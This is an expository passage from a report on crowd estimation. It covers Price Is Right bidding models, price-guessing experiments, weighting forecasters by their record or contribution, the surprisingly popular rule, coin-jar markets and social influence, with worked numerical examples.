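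An earlier bid may also change what the next person believes. The second player bid too low 84% of the time when the first bid was half the retail price, but less than 25% of the time when the first bid was 50% too high. This looks like anchoring, in which people's estimates move towards a number they have just heard. But Kvam points out that some prizes are easier to underestimate than others, so two people could make the same mistake without influencing each other. Second players who deliberately bid just above a low first bid would also add to the pattern.

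Contestants would still share an ignorance of prices even if they wrote down honest guesses in separate rooms. Bergner says people tend to remember sale prices, while the show uses full retail prices, which are usually much higher. A formula based on past games with known prices can correct the average error. If honest guesses were typically 20% too low, dividing them by 0.8 would roughly fix that. The correction would need regular updating, because one based on the 1970s bids would have been far too small by the 2010s.

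Even an up-to-date correction cannot add knowledge that the contestants lack. Solving Kvam's line for price turns a first bid of $1,000 into an estimated price of about $1,376. This removes the tendency to bid too low on expensive prizes, but dividing by the line's slope, 0.32, roughly triples the scatter, from $384 to $1,200. A formula could reduce that scatter by also using the typical price of prizes on the show, but much of its accuracy would then come from the show's records rather than the contestants.

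## Estimating a price from competing bids

In *The wisdom of the crowd playing The Price Is Right*, Lee, Zhang and Shi (2010) inferred the knowledge behind contestants' bids on the television show, using models of how people decide what to bid. They then combined that knowledge instead of the bids.

Research has found that a combined estimate can be better than individual players' estimates, especially when it is based on knowledge inferred from their bids. Steyvers and Miller's (2014) review of psychological research on groups, *Cognition and Collective Intelligence*, also reports that combining inferred beliefs did better than standard ways of combining bids. Navarro's university lecture *The wisdom of crowds* reports that the effect was strongest with a model in which the last two players bid strategically.

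In the games that Kvam studied, the second player bid under $10 or within $10 of the first bid only 3% of the time. The third player made this kind of bid 11% of the time, and the fourth did so far more often. Fourth players also made nearly all the $1 bids. A model that corrects the later bids for strategy therefore accounts for most of the obvious tactics.

The show's players may be easy to beat, because they reveal only their bids, which can be much further from the price than their private estimates. Researchers can make a fairer comparison in a laboratory by also asking people for their honest estimates.

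### From a belief to a bid

Lee and Shi (2010) model a three-player version of the game in *The Accuracy of Small-Group Estimation and the Wisdom of Crowds*. The players share the same incomplete knowledge of the price, which the model represents as a bell curve. Its mean, μ, is the price they think most likely, and its standard deviation, σ, is how uncertain they are. The aim is to find μ, which becomes the group's estimate.

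For any curve and any three bids, a player's chance of winning is the area under the curve between that player's bid and the next higher one. For the highest bidder, the area runs up to $50, because nothing in the experiment cost more than that.

The last player has the simplest decision. If the first two bids are $35 and $40, the only sensible bids are $1, $36 and $41. The table shows how often each would win under three possible beliefs about the price, all with a standard deviation of $5.

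| Most likely price | Bid $1 | Bid $36 | Bid $41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 84% | 9% | 1% |
| $38 | 27% | 31% | 27% |
| $44 | 4% | 16% | 61% |

In the model, players choose each bid with probability proportional to its chance of winning, so they don't always choose the best one. A bid that would win 30% of the time is twice as likely to be chosen as one that would win 15% of the time.

The second player does not know what the third will bid. The model therefore works out the second player's chance of winning against every possible third bid, and takes an average that gives more weight to the bids the third player is more likely to make:

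π₂(b) = Σ p₃(c) × w₂(b, c).

Here b is the second player's bid, c is a possible third bid, p₃(c) is the probability of that third bid, and w₂(b, c) is the second player's chance of winning if both bids are made. The sum Σ is over all possible third bids. The first player's chance of winning is the same kind of average, taken over every possible pair of later bids.

How the first player expects the others to bid can considerably change what we infer from the first bid. Kvam calculated that a first player facing three opponents who bid honestly should bid about 0.7 standard deviations below their own estimate. If the estimate is $1,000 and different people's estimates typically vary by $100, the best bid is $929. Against opponents who also bid strategically, the best first bid is $975, only 2.5% below the estimate, as mentioned earlier. A first bid of $929 could therefore come from an estimate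 of $1,000 or of about $953.

### Working back from the bids

So far, the model predicts bids from a belief. Bayes' rule lets us work backward from the players' actual bids, by adjusting the probability of each possible belief according to how well it predicted them.

Suppose that the three beliefs in the table are the only possible ones, that they start out equally probable, and that the third player chooses among the three sensible bids. Under the model, the probability that the player bids $1 is 89% if they think the price is about $30, 32% if they think it is about $38, and 4% if they think it is about $44. A $1 bid therefore changes the probabilities of the three beliefs from one third each to about 71%, 26% and 4%.

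For each possible curve, the full method multiplies the probability of the first bid, the probability of the second given the first, and the probability of the third given the first two. Lee and Shi did this for all 1,250 combinations of a whole-dollar mean from $1 to $50 and a whole-dollar standard deviation from $1 to $25. They treated all the curves as equally plausible at the start, chose the one with the highest product, and used its mean as the estimate.

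In one game, the bids were $13, $10 and $1. The most probable curve had a mean of $12 and a standard deviation of $3.

| Player | Bid | Prices at which it wins | Chance under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $13 | $13 and above | 37% |
| Second | $10 | From $10 to just under $13 | 38% |
| Third | $1 | From $1 to just under $10 | 25% |

The item cost $11, so the second player won and the estimate of $12 was $1 too high. The plain average of the bids is $8, which is $3 too low, because averaging treats the $1 bid as a literal guess.

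The third player's $1 bid was reasonable under this curve. It had a 25% chance of winning, about the same as a bid of $14 and slightly below the 26% chance for $11. The second player's $10 bid was reasonable too. Its chance of winning was 35%, close to the best available, after allowing for the roughly 13% chance that the third player would bid $11 or $12 and take part of the second player's range.

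The curve centred on $12 explains the three bids together better than a curve centred on $8 with the same standard deviation of $3. The $8 curve explains the $1 bid better, giving the third player a 15% probability of making it, compared with 9% for the $12 curve. But under the $8 curve, a first bid of $13 would have had at most a 5% chance of winning, so the first player would have been unlikely to make it.

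### An experiment with household goods

Lee and Shi tested the method with two sets of 50 household items from shopping websites. The items were familiar, but people were unlikely to know their exact prices, which were spread roughly evenly from $5 to $45. Participants saw a picture and description of each item, and learned its true price after giving their answers. There were four conditions:

- **Alone:** 22 people estimated the prices independently, 11 for each set of items.
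- **Alone, with two other estimates:** 25 people first saw two estimates of the same item, drawn at random from those of the people who had worked independently.
- **Cooperating:** five groups of three sat together and gave their estimates aloud in turn. They then discussed the item and agreed on a price.
- **Competing:** five groups of three played the bidding game. Each player heard the earlier bids and could not repeat them.

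In both kinds of group, three people stayed together for all 50 items and took turns going first. The table gives the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the misses, whether too high or too low. The last column gives the number of independent people whose average would be about as accurate.

| Source of the estimate | Mean absolute error | Equivalent independent people |
|---|---|---|
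| One person alone | $9.45 | 1 |
| One person who saw two other estimates | $9.36 | About 1 |
| Cooperating group, average of three estimates | $8.82 | About 1.5 |
| Cooperating group, agreed price | $8.79 | About 1.5 |
| Competing group, price inferred from bids | $8.05 | About 3 |
| Three independent people, averaged | $8.02 | 3 |
| All 11 independent people, averaged | $7.52 | 11 |

Competing groups did about as well as three independent people and clearly better than cooperating groups. But no three-person method was more accurate than asking people separately and averaging their answers, which is also much simpler. Lee and Shi found that using medians instead of means rarely changed an error by more than a few cents.

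People knew surprisingly little about these prices. The prices were spread evenly around $25, so answering $25 for every item would have given an average error of about $10. One person working alone did only about 55 cents better, while the average of 11 people's answers did about $2.50 better.

Most of the benefit came from the first few people. Going from one person to three reduced the error by $1.43, while going from three to 11 reduced it by only another 50 cents. The earlier formula for correlated errors fits this pattern well. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, applying the formula to the results for one and three people gives an error of $7.43 for 11 people, close to the actual $7.52. It also gives an error of about $7.20 for an unlimited crowd, which means most of the error was shared across people.

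Participants who saw two other estimates made poor use of them. Their error was $9.36, almost the same as if they had seen none. By the same formula, the average of two independent estimates would miss by about $8.40, so participants would have done better to ignore their own opinion and answer with the midpoint of the two estimates they saw.

In the cooperating groups, discussion made almost no difference to accuracy. The price the three people agreed on was, on average, only 3 cents more accurate than the mean of their estimates before discussion. If cooperation did reduce accuracy, it probably did so before the discussion, because the second and third people gave their estimates after hearing what others thought.

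### Why competition might help

Players in the competing groups also heard one another, so independence does not explain why their bids contained more information. A more likely reason is that the game penalizes agreement. In a cooperating group, someone who is unsure can roughly repeat the previous estimate. In the game, a bid just below someone else's wins at very few prices, and a bid just above it makes sense only if the player thinks the price is at least that high. Each player therefore has to decide whether the earlier bids were too high or too low.

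Competition does not always make people's answers more informative. Steyvers and Miller describe research on professional financial forecasters whose incentive to stand out from their colleagues outweighed the goal of accuracy. The average of their published forecasts could therefore differ from the average of what they believed. Steyvers and Miller suggest that a winner-takes-all contest may produce the most useful estimates when people know little about one another's answers. People then have a reason to use information that nobody else has, even if it makes their estimates riskier.

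The Price Is Right is winner-takes-all, but players learn a lot about each other's answers. A contest with sealed bids might therefore do better, and it would be easier to analyse because nobody could undercut a bid they had not heard.

Lee and Shi recommend competition when independent estimates are impossible, for example when experts share much of their training. Their experiment supports this only weakly, because it did not include experts.

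### How strong the evidence is

Lee and Shi compared five competing groups with five cooperating groups. The competing groups' errors were about 75 cents smaller on average, but they do not report how much the groups varied. If the groups' average errors typically varied by $1, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 63 cents between two sets of five groups. The advantage of competition could therefore be partly or entirely due to luck.

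The result for three independent people is more stable because Lee and Shi averaged over every possible trio. With 11 people for each set of items, there are 330 trios, although many share members. The 3-cent difference between the independent trios and the competing groups is far too small to be meaningful.

The experiment also used different people in each condition, so the members of the cooperating groups may simply have known less about prices. A better design would have asked everyone for private estimates before putting them into groups. Lee and Shi also suggest comparing the people who saw two estimates while working alone with the people who spoke last in cooperating groups. Both had received two other estimates on average, so a difference between them would suggest that the group itself had an effect.

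It is also unclear how much of the competing groups' success came from competition and how much from the model. Lee and Shi do not report the error of the plain average of the bids, which would have shown how much the model improved the estimates, because they say averaging the bids makes no sense. Simpler corrections, such as dropping the $1 bids, were also worth testing. The study of the television show is better evidence on this point because it compared combining inferred knowledge with combining the bids themselves.

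The model had one advantage over averaging, since it used the fact that no item cost more than $50. This probably helped only a little, because the participants saw the true prices as they went along and could learn the range themselves. On television, where some prizes cost several times as much as others, the person running the model would have to choose a suitable limit.

### When players do not follow the model

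Lee and Shi's model of strategic bidding allows for the fact that contestants often miss the best bid. Lee and Shi write that players choose the bid most likely to win, but their formulas also give other bids some probability. In the game with bids of $13, $10 and $1, the model gives the third player only about a 26% chance of choosing one of the three sensible bids ($1, $11 or $14). A bid of $5 is almost as probable as $1 because it wins at nearly all the same prices. Fourth players on the show made a sensible bid, or came within $10 of one, at more than twice that 26% rate.

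Habits that push many bids in the same direction therefore do more harm than random mistakes. If contestants bid low because they are afraid of going over, the model will treat some of that caution as a belief that the prize is cheap, and its estimate will be too low.

The assumption that all players share one belief is another weakness. Real players disagree, and the model can account for their disagreement only as strategy, chance or a larger σ. It also doesn't account for players who change their minds after hearing a bid. If the first player bids far too low and persuades the second, the model counts one mistake as two pieces of evidence. Lee and Shi planned to test versions in which players have different information.

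The model probably fits the laboratory game better than the television show. Healy and Noussair found that people's bids match the theory much more closely with three bidders than with four. Lee and Shi used three, and their participants played 50 rounds, which gave them far more practice than a contestant gets.

Kvam used a different method to infer beliefs from bids on the show. He treated a bid just above someone else's as *censored* data, meaning it gives only a range for the player's belief. His program began by replacing each of these bids with a rough guess. If the first three bids are $700, $800 and $900, the program starts as follows.

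| Fourth bid | What it suggests about the player's belief | Starting guess |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | Below $700 | About $350 |
| $801 | Between $801 and $900 | About $850 |
| $901 | $901 or more | About $1,081, which is 20% above the bid |

The program then fitted lines that predicted each player's bid from the prize's true price and the earlier bids. It used the lines to improve its guesses, fitted the lines again, and repeated both steps until the numbers settled after four rounds. Kvam got nearly the same results from the starting guesses alone.

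This method lets players have different beliefs and does not require them to bid well. But Kvam's version uses the true price of each prize, so it cannot estimate an unknown price. He designed it to study contestants' strategy. Someone could adapt it by replacing the strategic bids with the starting guesses and averaging them, which would be a simple test of whether the more complicated model is worth the effort.

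### Correcting other distorted answers

People's answers can differ from what they know even when they have no reason to hide it. For example, people tend to overestimate small percentages and underestimate large ones. Averaging doesn't remove this error either, because people share it.

Lee and Danileiko (2014), in *Using cognitive models to combine probability estimates*, tried to correct it with a model. They asked 145 online workers 40 general-knowledge questions with percentages as answers, such as how much of the world's fresh water is permanent ice or snow. In a second experiment, 145 workers answered 40 questions about football, such as how likely a team leading at half-time is to win.

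The model converts each probability p into its *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). This is zero at 50%, positive above and negative below. A person's perceived log-odds are the true log-odds multiplied by a number δ, which is usually between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.5, a true value of 90% seems like 75%, and a true value of 5% seems like 19%. Reversing the formula turns the 75% back into 90%. The model also estimates how precise each person is and gives more precise people more influence.

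In both experiments, the model's estimates were more accurate than the mean and the median, although it had no access to the right answers. The general-knowledge result is more reliable, because the published answers to the football questions contain at least one contradiction. They give a team that leads at half-time a 78% chance of winning and a 29% chance of losing, which add up to more than 100%.

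People's answers alone cannot show how strong the distortion is, because halving every δ and doubling all the true log-odds would leave the model's predictions unchanged. Comparing people shows who distorts more, but the overall amount has to come from the model's starting assumptions, which Lee and Danileiko based on earlier research. For The Price Is Right, much of this information comes from the rules, which determine when a low bid is good strategy but do not show how far people's honest beliefs about prices are from the truth.

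## When a few people know more than the crowd

The best way to combine answers depends on whether some people are reliably better than others. If doing well on one question doesn't help much to predict who will do well on the next, there are no experts to find and the crowd is hard to beat. If the same few people keep doing well, a plain average wastes much of what they know.

### Why prices and populations differ

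The online experiment by Simoiu and colleagues includes an example of each case. Nearly 100 undergraduates helped write its 1,000 questions, on subjects from dog breeds to the calories in a meal. The 1,707 participants, all in the United States, gave about 510,000 answers. An average of more than 100 people answered each question in each of four conditions. The results below come from the condition in which nobody saw anyone else's answers.

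The crowd's answer was the median for numerical questions and the most popular option for multiple-choice questions. The table shows the average percentage of individuals that the crowd beat, first on single questions and then on a whole subject.

| Type of question | Single questions | Whole subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 66% | 86% |
| Multiple choice | 60% | 87% |

Ties lower the multiple-choice figure for single questions, because when the crowd and most individuals all choose the right option, they share a middling rank. The crowd got 72% of these questions right, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

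The crowd ranks much higher over a whole subject because it is consistent. Suppose individuals' ranks on each question were pure luck, equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. Over 20 questions, their good and bad results would largely cancel out, and about two thirds of people would have an average rank between 44 and 56. A crowd that averaged 62 would then beat about 97% of them, even if it never came close to winning any question.

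Two of the numerical subjects were Amazon product prices and country populations. The crowd did equally well on single questions in both, but its performance on each subject as a whole differed between the two.

| Subject | Average rank on single questions | Rank over the whole subject | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail prices | 62 | 94 | 32 points |
| Country populations | 62 | 75 | 13 points |

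For prices, hardly anyone was reliably better than anyone else, and the crowd's final rank was close to the 97 expected from luck alone. For populations, some people stayed ahead of the crowd across the 20 questions. If average ranks roughly follow a bell curve, people's average ranks varied more than twice as much for populations as for prices. In the other subjects too, the crowd's rank rose more when individuals were less consistent.

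This suggests scoring people on a series of questions with known answers before looking for experts, to see whether those who do well on the first half also do well on the second. If they don't, there is little reason to prefer anyone's answer to the crowd's.

The pricing result is about ordinary people recruited online. Professional buyers or appraisers might well be consistent.

### Comparisons with experts

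The quiz-show figures mentioned at the start, 91% for studio audiences and 65% for experts, come from *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire*. *Elicitation and aggregation of multimodal estimates improve wisdom of crowd effects* repeats the figures as evidence that crowds can beat experts. But the questions get harder as the prizes grow, and contestants decide when to use each kind of help. They may ask the audience about popular culture early on and save the expert, usually a friend they telephone, for something obscure.

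Differences in question difficulty could explain the whole gap. Suppose audiences and experts both get 95% of easy questions and 55% of hard ones right. If 90% of the audience's questions are easy, the audience will be right 91% of the time. If only 25% of the expert's questions are easy, the expert will be right 65% of the time. These proportions are invented, but we cannot rule them out from the quiz-show figures alone.

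Crowds with little knowledge sometimes match an expert benchmark. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, describe research on three soccer and two tennis tournaments. Predictions based only on whether people recognised the competitors' names were as accurate as predictions based on the official rankings. Fame is a useful clue in sport because successful players get more coverage.

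The same kind of intuition can mislead a crowd that bets against a *point spread*, which is a handicap for the stronger team. If the spread is 7, a bet on the favourite wins only if the favourite wins by more than 7 points. Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011), in *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, ran an experiment in which fans bet more than $20,000 over a season of American football. The spreads put favourites at a disadvantage, but the crowd preferred them even when the fans knew this. The bias grew as the season went on.

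Taking a majority vote makes this kind of bias worse. If each of 101 fans independently has a 60% chance of choosing the favourite, the majority will choose the favourite about 98% of the time. Simoiu and colleagues mention a football prediction contest in which a crowd of thousands chose the favourite in over 90% of games, although favourites and underdogs were equally likely to beat the spread. Shank's *NFL Betting Biases, Profitable Strategies, and the Wisdom of the Crowd* reports that in real betting, the share of bets on the favourite rises as more people bet.

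When Simmons and colleagues had fans estimate the difference in points instead of picking a side, the crowd's predictions were unbiased and more accurate. Suppose the spread is 8 and three fans expect the favourite to win by 3, 6 and 9 points. Their average is 6, so the crowd should bet on the underdog. If the fans only have to pick a side, they may all choose the favourite because they think it is the better team.

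Crowds have also failed at evaluating engineering designs. In a 2015 study by Burnap and others, summarised by Simoiu and colleagues, the crowd included experts but also groups of people who were consistently wrong. Averaging the evaluations worked poorly, and so did a model that looked for agreement. Such a model can wrongly identify people who share an error as experts, as with the basketball rankings discussed earlier.

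Huang, Broomell and Golman report in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd* that panels of experts with different sources of knowledge are generally more accurate than a single expert. But Mannes and colleagues point out that a panel of independent, less skilled people can do better than a panel of more skilled people whose errors are correlated.

The earlier formula for correlated errors shows how amateurs can beat experts. Suppose five experts have typical errors of $20 with a correlation of 0.6, and ten amateurs have typical errors of $30 with a correlation of 0.1. Neither group is biased overall. The experts' average will typically miss by about $16.50, and the amateurs' by about $13.

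### Choosing a small crowd by its record

Averaging the estimates of a few people with good records uses expertise without relying on a single person. The table shows five people's average errors on past prices and their estimates for a new product, which costs $100.

| Person | Average past error | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $92 |
| B | $12 | $110 |
| C | $15 | $104 |
| D | $45 | $50 |
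| E | $60 | $44 |

The mean of all five estimates is $80. The mean for the three people with the best records is $102, which is closer to the true value than either $80 or the $92 estimate from the person with the best record. Choosing three people removes the worst guesses and still lets some errors cancel.

Mannes and colleagues recommend groups of about three to six people. In their later paper on select crowds, they used simulations and 90 existing data sets and found that groups of five knowledgeable people were very accurate in a wide range of situations.

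Goldstein, McAfee and Suri, in *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, tested much larger groups using an online game, Fantasy Premier League. Each participant, called a manager, picks a team of real players from English soccer and scores points when those players do well. Every week, managers name one of their players as captain, and that player's points count double. The crowd's choice is the player most managers name as captain.

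The researchers first checked that skill persists. The number of seasons managers had played and their past rankings explained 23% of the variation in their 2012–13 scores. The researchers then used only earlier seasons to predict how good each of 61,635 managers would be, and compared ways of choosing a captain in 2012–13.

| Way of choosing captains | Captains' points over the season |
|---|---|
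| Copy a random manager | 212 |
| Copy a random manager from the predicted top 100 | 277 |
| Follow the most popular choice of all 61,635 | About 280 |
| Copy a random manager from the predicted top 10 | 302 |
| Follow the most popular choice of a top group, of any size up to 10,000 | More than 300 |

This is one of the few tests that directly compare a crowd with experts chosen beforehand. On average, the top ten managers beat the whole crowd. A crowd of good managers did better than most of its members, since 93% of the top 10,000 scored 300 or less with their own captains. Giving better managers more votes made little further difference.

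The results cover only one season, and the game restricted managers' choices. They had a limited budget for players and could name only captains from their own teams. The exact results for very small groups also fluctuated, because a single vote could change the captain.

Goldstein and colleagues also worked out when adding a person improves a majority vote between two options. Call the amount by which someone's chance of being right exceeds 50% their edge. In a group of k people, the total edge grows with each new member, but the random variation in the vote grows roughly with the square root of k. If everyone's votes are independent and equally variable, a new person helps when

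new person's edge ÷ group's average edge ≥ √(k² + k) − k.

The right-hand side is 0.41 for a group of one and approaches 0.5 as the group grows, so a new member of a large group needs about half the edge of the existing members. If the existing members are each right 70% of the time, their edge is 20 points, and the new member needs an edge of about 10 points, or a 60% chance of being right.

In one example, the best person is right 80% of the time, and each further person's edge over chance is 2% smaller than the previous person's. A majority vote is most accurate with 61 people. With thousands, it is less accurate than the best person alone, even though everyone is right more than half the time.

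People's past performance does not show whether they make similar errors. Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Who Should Be the Captain This Week?*, used social media posts to form diverse crowds for the same soccer game. These crowds beat groups of the top 10% and top 20% of managers by past performance. Choosing the best crowd may therefore require considering both skill and diversity.

Choosing people by their record also fails when the record is mostly luck. The economist who led a newspaper's panel and then fell to 34th had a good record, but it was too short to be reliable. For retail prices, where Simoiu and colleagues found almost no consistent differences between people, the top five would be little better than any other five, and selecting them would discard useful answers from everyone else.

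Test questions can supply a track record for experts who have none. In the risk analyst Roger Cooke's method, experts first answer questions whose answers the organisers know, and those who do better get more weight. Reviews differ on how well this works. Budescu and Chen say the weighted average has generally beaten the plain one, but Steyvers and Miller argue that some early tests were too favourable because they used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the results. They cite a fairer test in which weighting made almost no difference. They also note that organisers may need experts most where there are no known answers to test them on.

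### Weighting people by what they add

Budescu and Chen measure a person's *contribution*, which is slightly different from the person's record. It is how much better the crowd's forecasts are with that person than without them, averaged over past questions.

Suppose that three people give the probability of an event, and it happens. For a yes-or-no question, the crowd's score is

100 − 100 × (1 − p)²,

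where p is the average probability the crowd gave to what actually happened. A perfect forecast scores 100, and a forecast of 50% scores 75. The three people say 90%, 50% and 40%, so the average is 60% and the crowd scores 84.

| Person left out | Average of the other two | Score without that person | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, who said 90% | 45% | 69.75 | +14.25 |
| B, who said 50% | 65% | 87.75 | −3.75 |
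| C, who said 40% | 70% | 91 | −7 |

If all three had said 95%, they would have had excellent scores but contributions of zero. People therefore earn weight by being right when the crowd is wrong. This also makes comparisons fairer when people choose their own questions, because nobody gains by answering only easy ones.

The method drops everyone whose average contribution is negative and weights the others in proportion to their contributions. Suppose A, B and C have average contributions of +2, +1 and −1 over many questions. On a new question, they forecast 80%, 50% and 20%. The plain average is 50%, but the weighted forecast is (2 × 80% + 1 × 50%) ÷ 3 = 70%.

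Budescu and Chen tested this on a website where volunteers forecast current events. They used 104 events and the 420 people who had answered at least ten questions. To forecast each event, they calculated the weights from all the other events.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| 220 people with positive contributions, weighted | 88.26 |
| The same 220 people, equally weighted | 86.46 |
| All 420 people, equally weighted | 83.73 |
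| 220 people with the best past scores, weighted by score | 80.07 |
| All 420 people, weighted by past score | 77.35 |

About 60% of the gain over the plain average came from choosing the right people, and the rest from weighting them. The poor results from weighting by past scores are puzzling, because weights proportional to the scores would mostly be similar and should give a result close to the plain average. The version in the paper probably gave a few people much more weight, so the poor results are not strong evidence against using past records in general.

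Budescu and Chen calculated the weights for each event from all the other events, so some forecasts drew on later events. They therefore also forecast 90 new events using only results that were already known. The weighted forecast had a mean score of 87.90, compared with 83.56 for the plain average, and was better on 71 of the 90 events. But on the 16 economic events it scored 78.59, about five points worse than the plain average.

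Budescu and Chen also applied the method to professional forecasters surveyed by the European Central Bank between 1999 and 2011. Depending on the survey, these forecasters gave probabilities for between seven and 22 ranges of inflation and economic growth, which Budescu and Chen merged into seven. Someone who knew nothing and gave all seven the same probability would have scored about 57.1.

| Forecast | Plain average | Contribution weights |
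|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 57.86 | 60.97 |
| Economic growth | 53.39 | 54.48 |

For growth, even the weighted average of professionals' forecasts did worse than spreading the probability evenly across the possible outcomes. Weighting cannot help when none of the forecasters has the relevant knowledge. Expertise was also narrow, since 41% of the forecasters improved the crowd's forecasts for either inflation or growth but not both.

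For inflation, the plain average of the six best contributors did best, with a score of 62.57. Using fewer than three people did worse than averaging everyone. Budescu and Chen found the best size by comparing the results, so a group of six may not do as well in future. Still, six is within the range that Mannes and colleagues recommend.

The method needs many questions with known outcomes, and the same people have to keep answering. The weights can adapt as people improve or get worse, but they are unreliable at first. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later applied the method to a multi-year geopolitical forecasting tournament. In the slides *Contribution weighted model*, Chen adds that the method works best when the crowd contains real expertise, which training or teamwork can provide.

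### Choosing the surprisingly popular answer

Some questions come up only once, so there is no record to use. For these, *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a rule based on an idea mentioned earlier for rankings, which is to ask people what they think others will answer. As PsyPost explains, each person gives an answer and predicts how popular each answer will be. The rule picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

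Steyvers and Miller give the example of whether Chicago is the capital of Illinois. The capital is Springfield, but many people assume it is Chicago because that is the state's best-known city. Suppose that 60% of people say yes and expect 90% of others to agree. The 40% who say no know that the mistake is common, so they expect 70% of people to say yes.

| Answer | Average prediction | Actual share | Difference |
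|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 82% | 60% | −22 points |
| No | 18% | 40% | +22 points |

When asked whether Chicago is the capital of Illinois, most people wrongly say yes. The "surprisingly popular" method picks "no" instead, because more people give that answer than respondents predicted. Weighting votes by confidence might not help, because people who have never heard of Springfield, the actual capital, may be very sure about Chicago.

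Prelec and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about how people vote, the rule gives the best answer and choosing the most popular or most confident answer can fail. As with rankings, the rule relies on informed people anticipating the popular mistake.

People who know the right answer do not always anticipate how many others will get it wrong. Suppose that 80% of people correctly reject a rumour and, unaware of how far it has spread, expect 95% to reject it. The 20% who believe the rumour know that their view is unusual and expect 90% to reject it. On average, people predict that 6% will believe the rumour. Because 20% actually do, belief is the surprisingly popular answer, and the rule selects it even though the majority was right.

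Steyvers and Miller also question how well this approach will work for forecasts, because nobody knows the answer yet and people may misjudge what others expect. For prices, the simplest version would need people to choose between fixed options, such as whether a prize costs more or less than $1,000.

### Letting people trade on what they know

A market can give informed people more influence without anyone having to identify them. Palan and colleagues tested this with 144 students in Innsbruck, who estimated the value of coins in four jars and then traded the jars on computers. The jars were worth about €25 on average.

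The students worked in groups of eight. Each student held a jar for 15 seconds and estimated its value. Two students in each group then received no further information, two learned how many €1 coins the jar held, two learned the numbers of €1 and 20-cent coins, and two learned the numbers of all but the 1-cent coins (€1, 20-cent and 5-cent). The students revised their estimates and traded for three minutes. They traded each jar in three rounds, and each student had each level of information for one jar.

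Half of the sessions used a *continuous double auction*, in which traders can post offers to buy or sell, or accept other people's offers, at any time. The other half used a *call auction*, which collects everyone's offers and then carries out all the trades at a single price.

The table shows how far each method fell below the true value in the first round of trading. The errors are on a logarithmic scale, where small values are close to percentages.

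| Method | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| Continuous auction, midpoint between the final offers to buy and sell | 4.3 |
| Continuous auction, last price | 5.1 |
| Continuous auction, median price | 6.1 |
| Median of the students' estimates | 16.1 |
| Call auction price | 16.7 |
| Mean of the students' estimates, arithmetic or geometric | 18.7 to 20.9 |

The continuous auction did much better than the averages, but the call auction did not. A likely reason is that continuous trading gives people time to react to one another's offers. Letting people back their beliefs with money cannot alone explain the difference, because both auctions did that.

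One jar held €24.51. The two best-informed students knew it contained at least €23.25, so buying it for €20 guaranteed a profit. They could keep buying and push the price up, and students with less information could see that somebody was willing to pay more. In a plain average, those two together would have had only a quarter of the weight.

The students with the most information earned about 3.3% more than the rest. Those with partial information earned no more than those with none, and their estimates remained well below the true value. The best-informed students' estimates were close to the true value on average. The market is useful when nobody knows who has the best information, because an organiser who knew could have asked those students directly.

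Palan and colleagues point out an important weakness in the experiment. Estimates and prices tended to be too low in every session, so any method that produced higher numbers would look more accurate. Testing the auction on something that people overestimate would show whether it combines information better. A continuous market also takes more time and equipment than a survey, and it may produce no useful price if few people trade.

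## What changes when people see one another's answers

Traders in the coin market watched each other's offers, and the continuous auction came closer to the true values than their averaged estimates did. But seeing other people's answers does not always help. *Social influence* is the change in a person's answer caused by learning others' answers. Experiments on it seem to contradict one another, partly because it can make individuals more accurate while leaving the crowd's aggregate answer unchanged or making it worse.

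Suppose, for example, that the four people who guessed the price of a $100 prize earlier all see the mean of their guesses, move their guesses halfway towards it, and then repeat this twice.

| Round | Guesses | Mean | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | $60, $90, $110, $120 | $95 | $20 |
| After one revision | $77.50, $92.50, $102.50, $107.50 | $95 | $10 |
| After two | $86.25, $93.75, $98.75, $101.25 | $95 | $5.63 |
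| After three | $90.63, $94.38, $96.88, $98.13 | $95 | $5 |

By the end, all four people are more accurate than at the start, but their mean is still $5 too low. Their answers are now close together and all below the true price. A shop owner who saw only the final answers would have good reason to think the prize costs less than $100.

### Three effects in the Zurich experiment

Lorenz and colleagues used a similar process with the 144 Zurich students whose first answers appear earlier in the report. They put the students in groups of 12 and asked them each of the six questions five times. On two questions, students saw only their own previous answer between rounds. On another two, they also saw the arithmetic mean of the group's last answers, and on the remaining two they saw everyone's answers from all earlier rounds. The questions used for each condition varied between groups. The students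 earned money for accuracy in every round, and nothing for agreeing with others or beating them.

Seeing other people's answers made the students' answers much less diverse, but the error of the group's average changed only slightly. Without this feedback, neither changed much. The researchers measured both diversity and error on a logarithmic scale.

Feedback also left the truth nearer the edge of each group's range of answers. To measure this, the researchers counted how many of the 12 answers were at or below the truth and how many were at or above it, and took the smaller number as the group's score. A score of 6 means the truth is in the middle of the answers, and 0 means it is outside their range. Feedback lowered the score by about one point.

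The drop was larger when students saw the average than when they saw everyone's answers. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* may explain why. In this later experiment, which also used groups of 12, people followed a displayed average substantially more than a list of individual answers.

The third effect was greater confidence. Students rated their certainty from 1 to 6 after their first and last answers, and it rose significantly more with feedback than without. Lorenz and colleagues call this a trap, since the groups had become more confident without becoming clearly more accurate. But some of the extra confidence was justified, because the students were rating their own answers, and those had improved on average. By the diversity prediction theorem, if diversity falls and the crowd's error does not rise, the average individual squared error must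 fall.

Lorenz and colleagues note that the groups' error fell slightly under social influence, especially when students saw the average. They concluded that influence can undermine the wisdom of crowds, but their data do not show that it made the aggregate worse. The groups did lose a useful spread of answers. Someone who consults 12 advisers can normally treat wide disagreement as a warning, but loses that warning if the advisers have already read one another's estimates.

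### Gains from a short discussion

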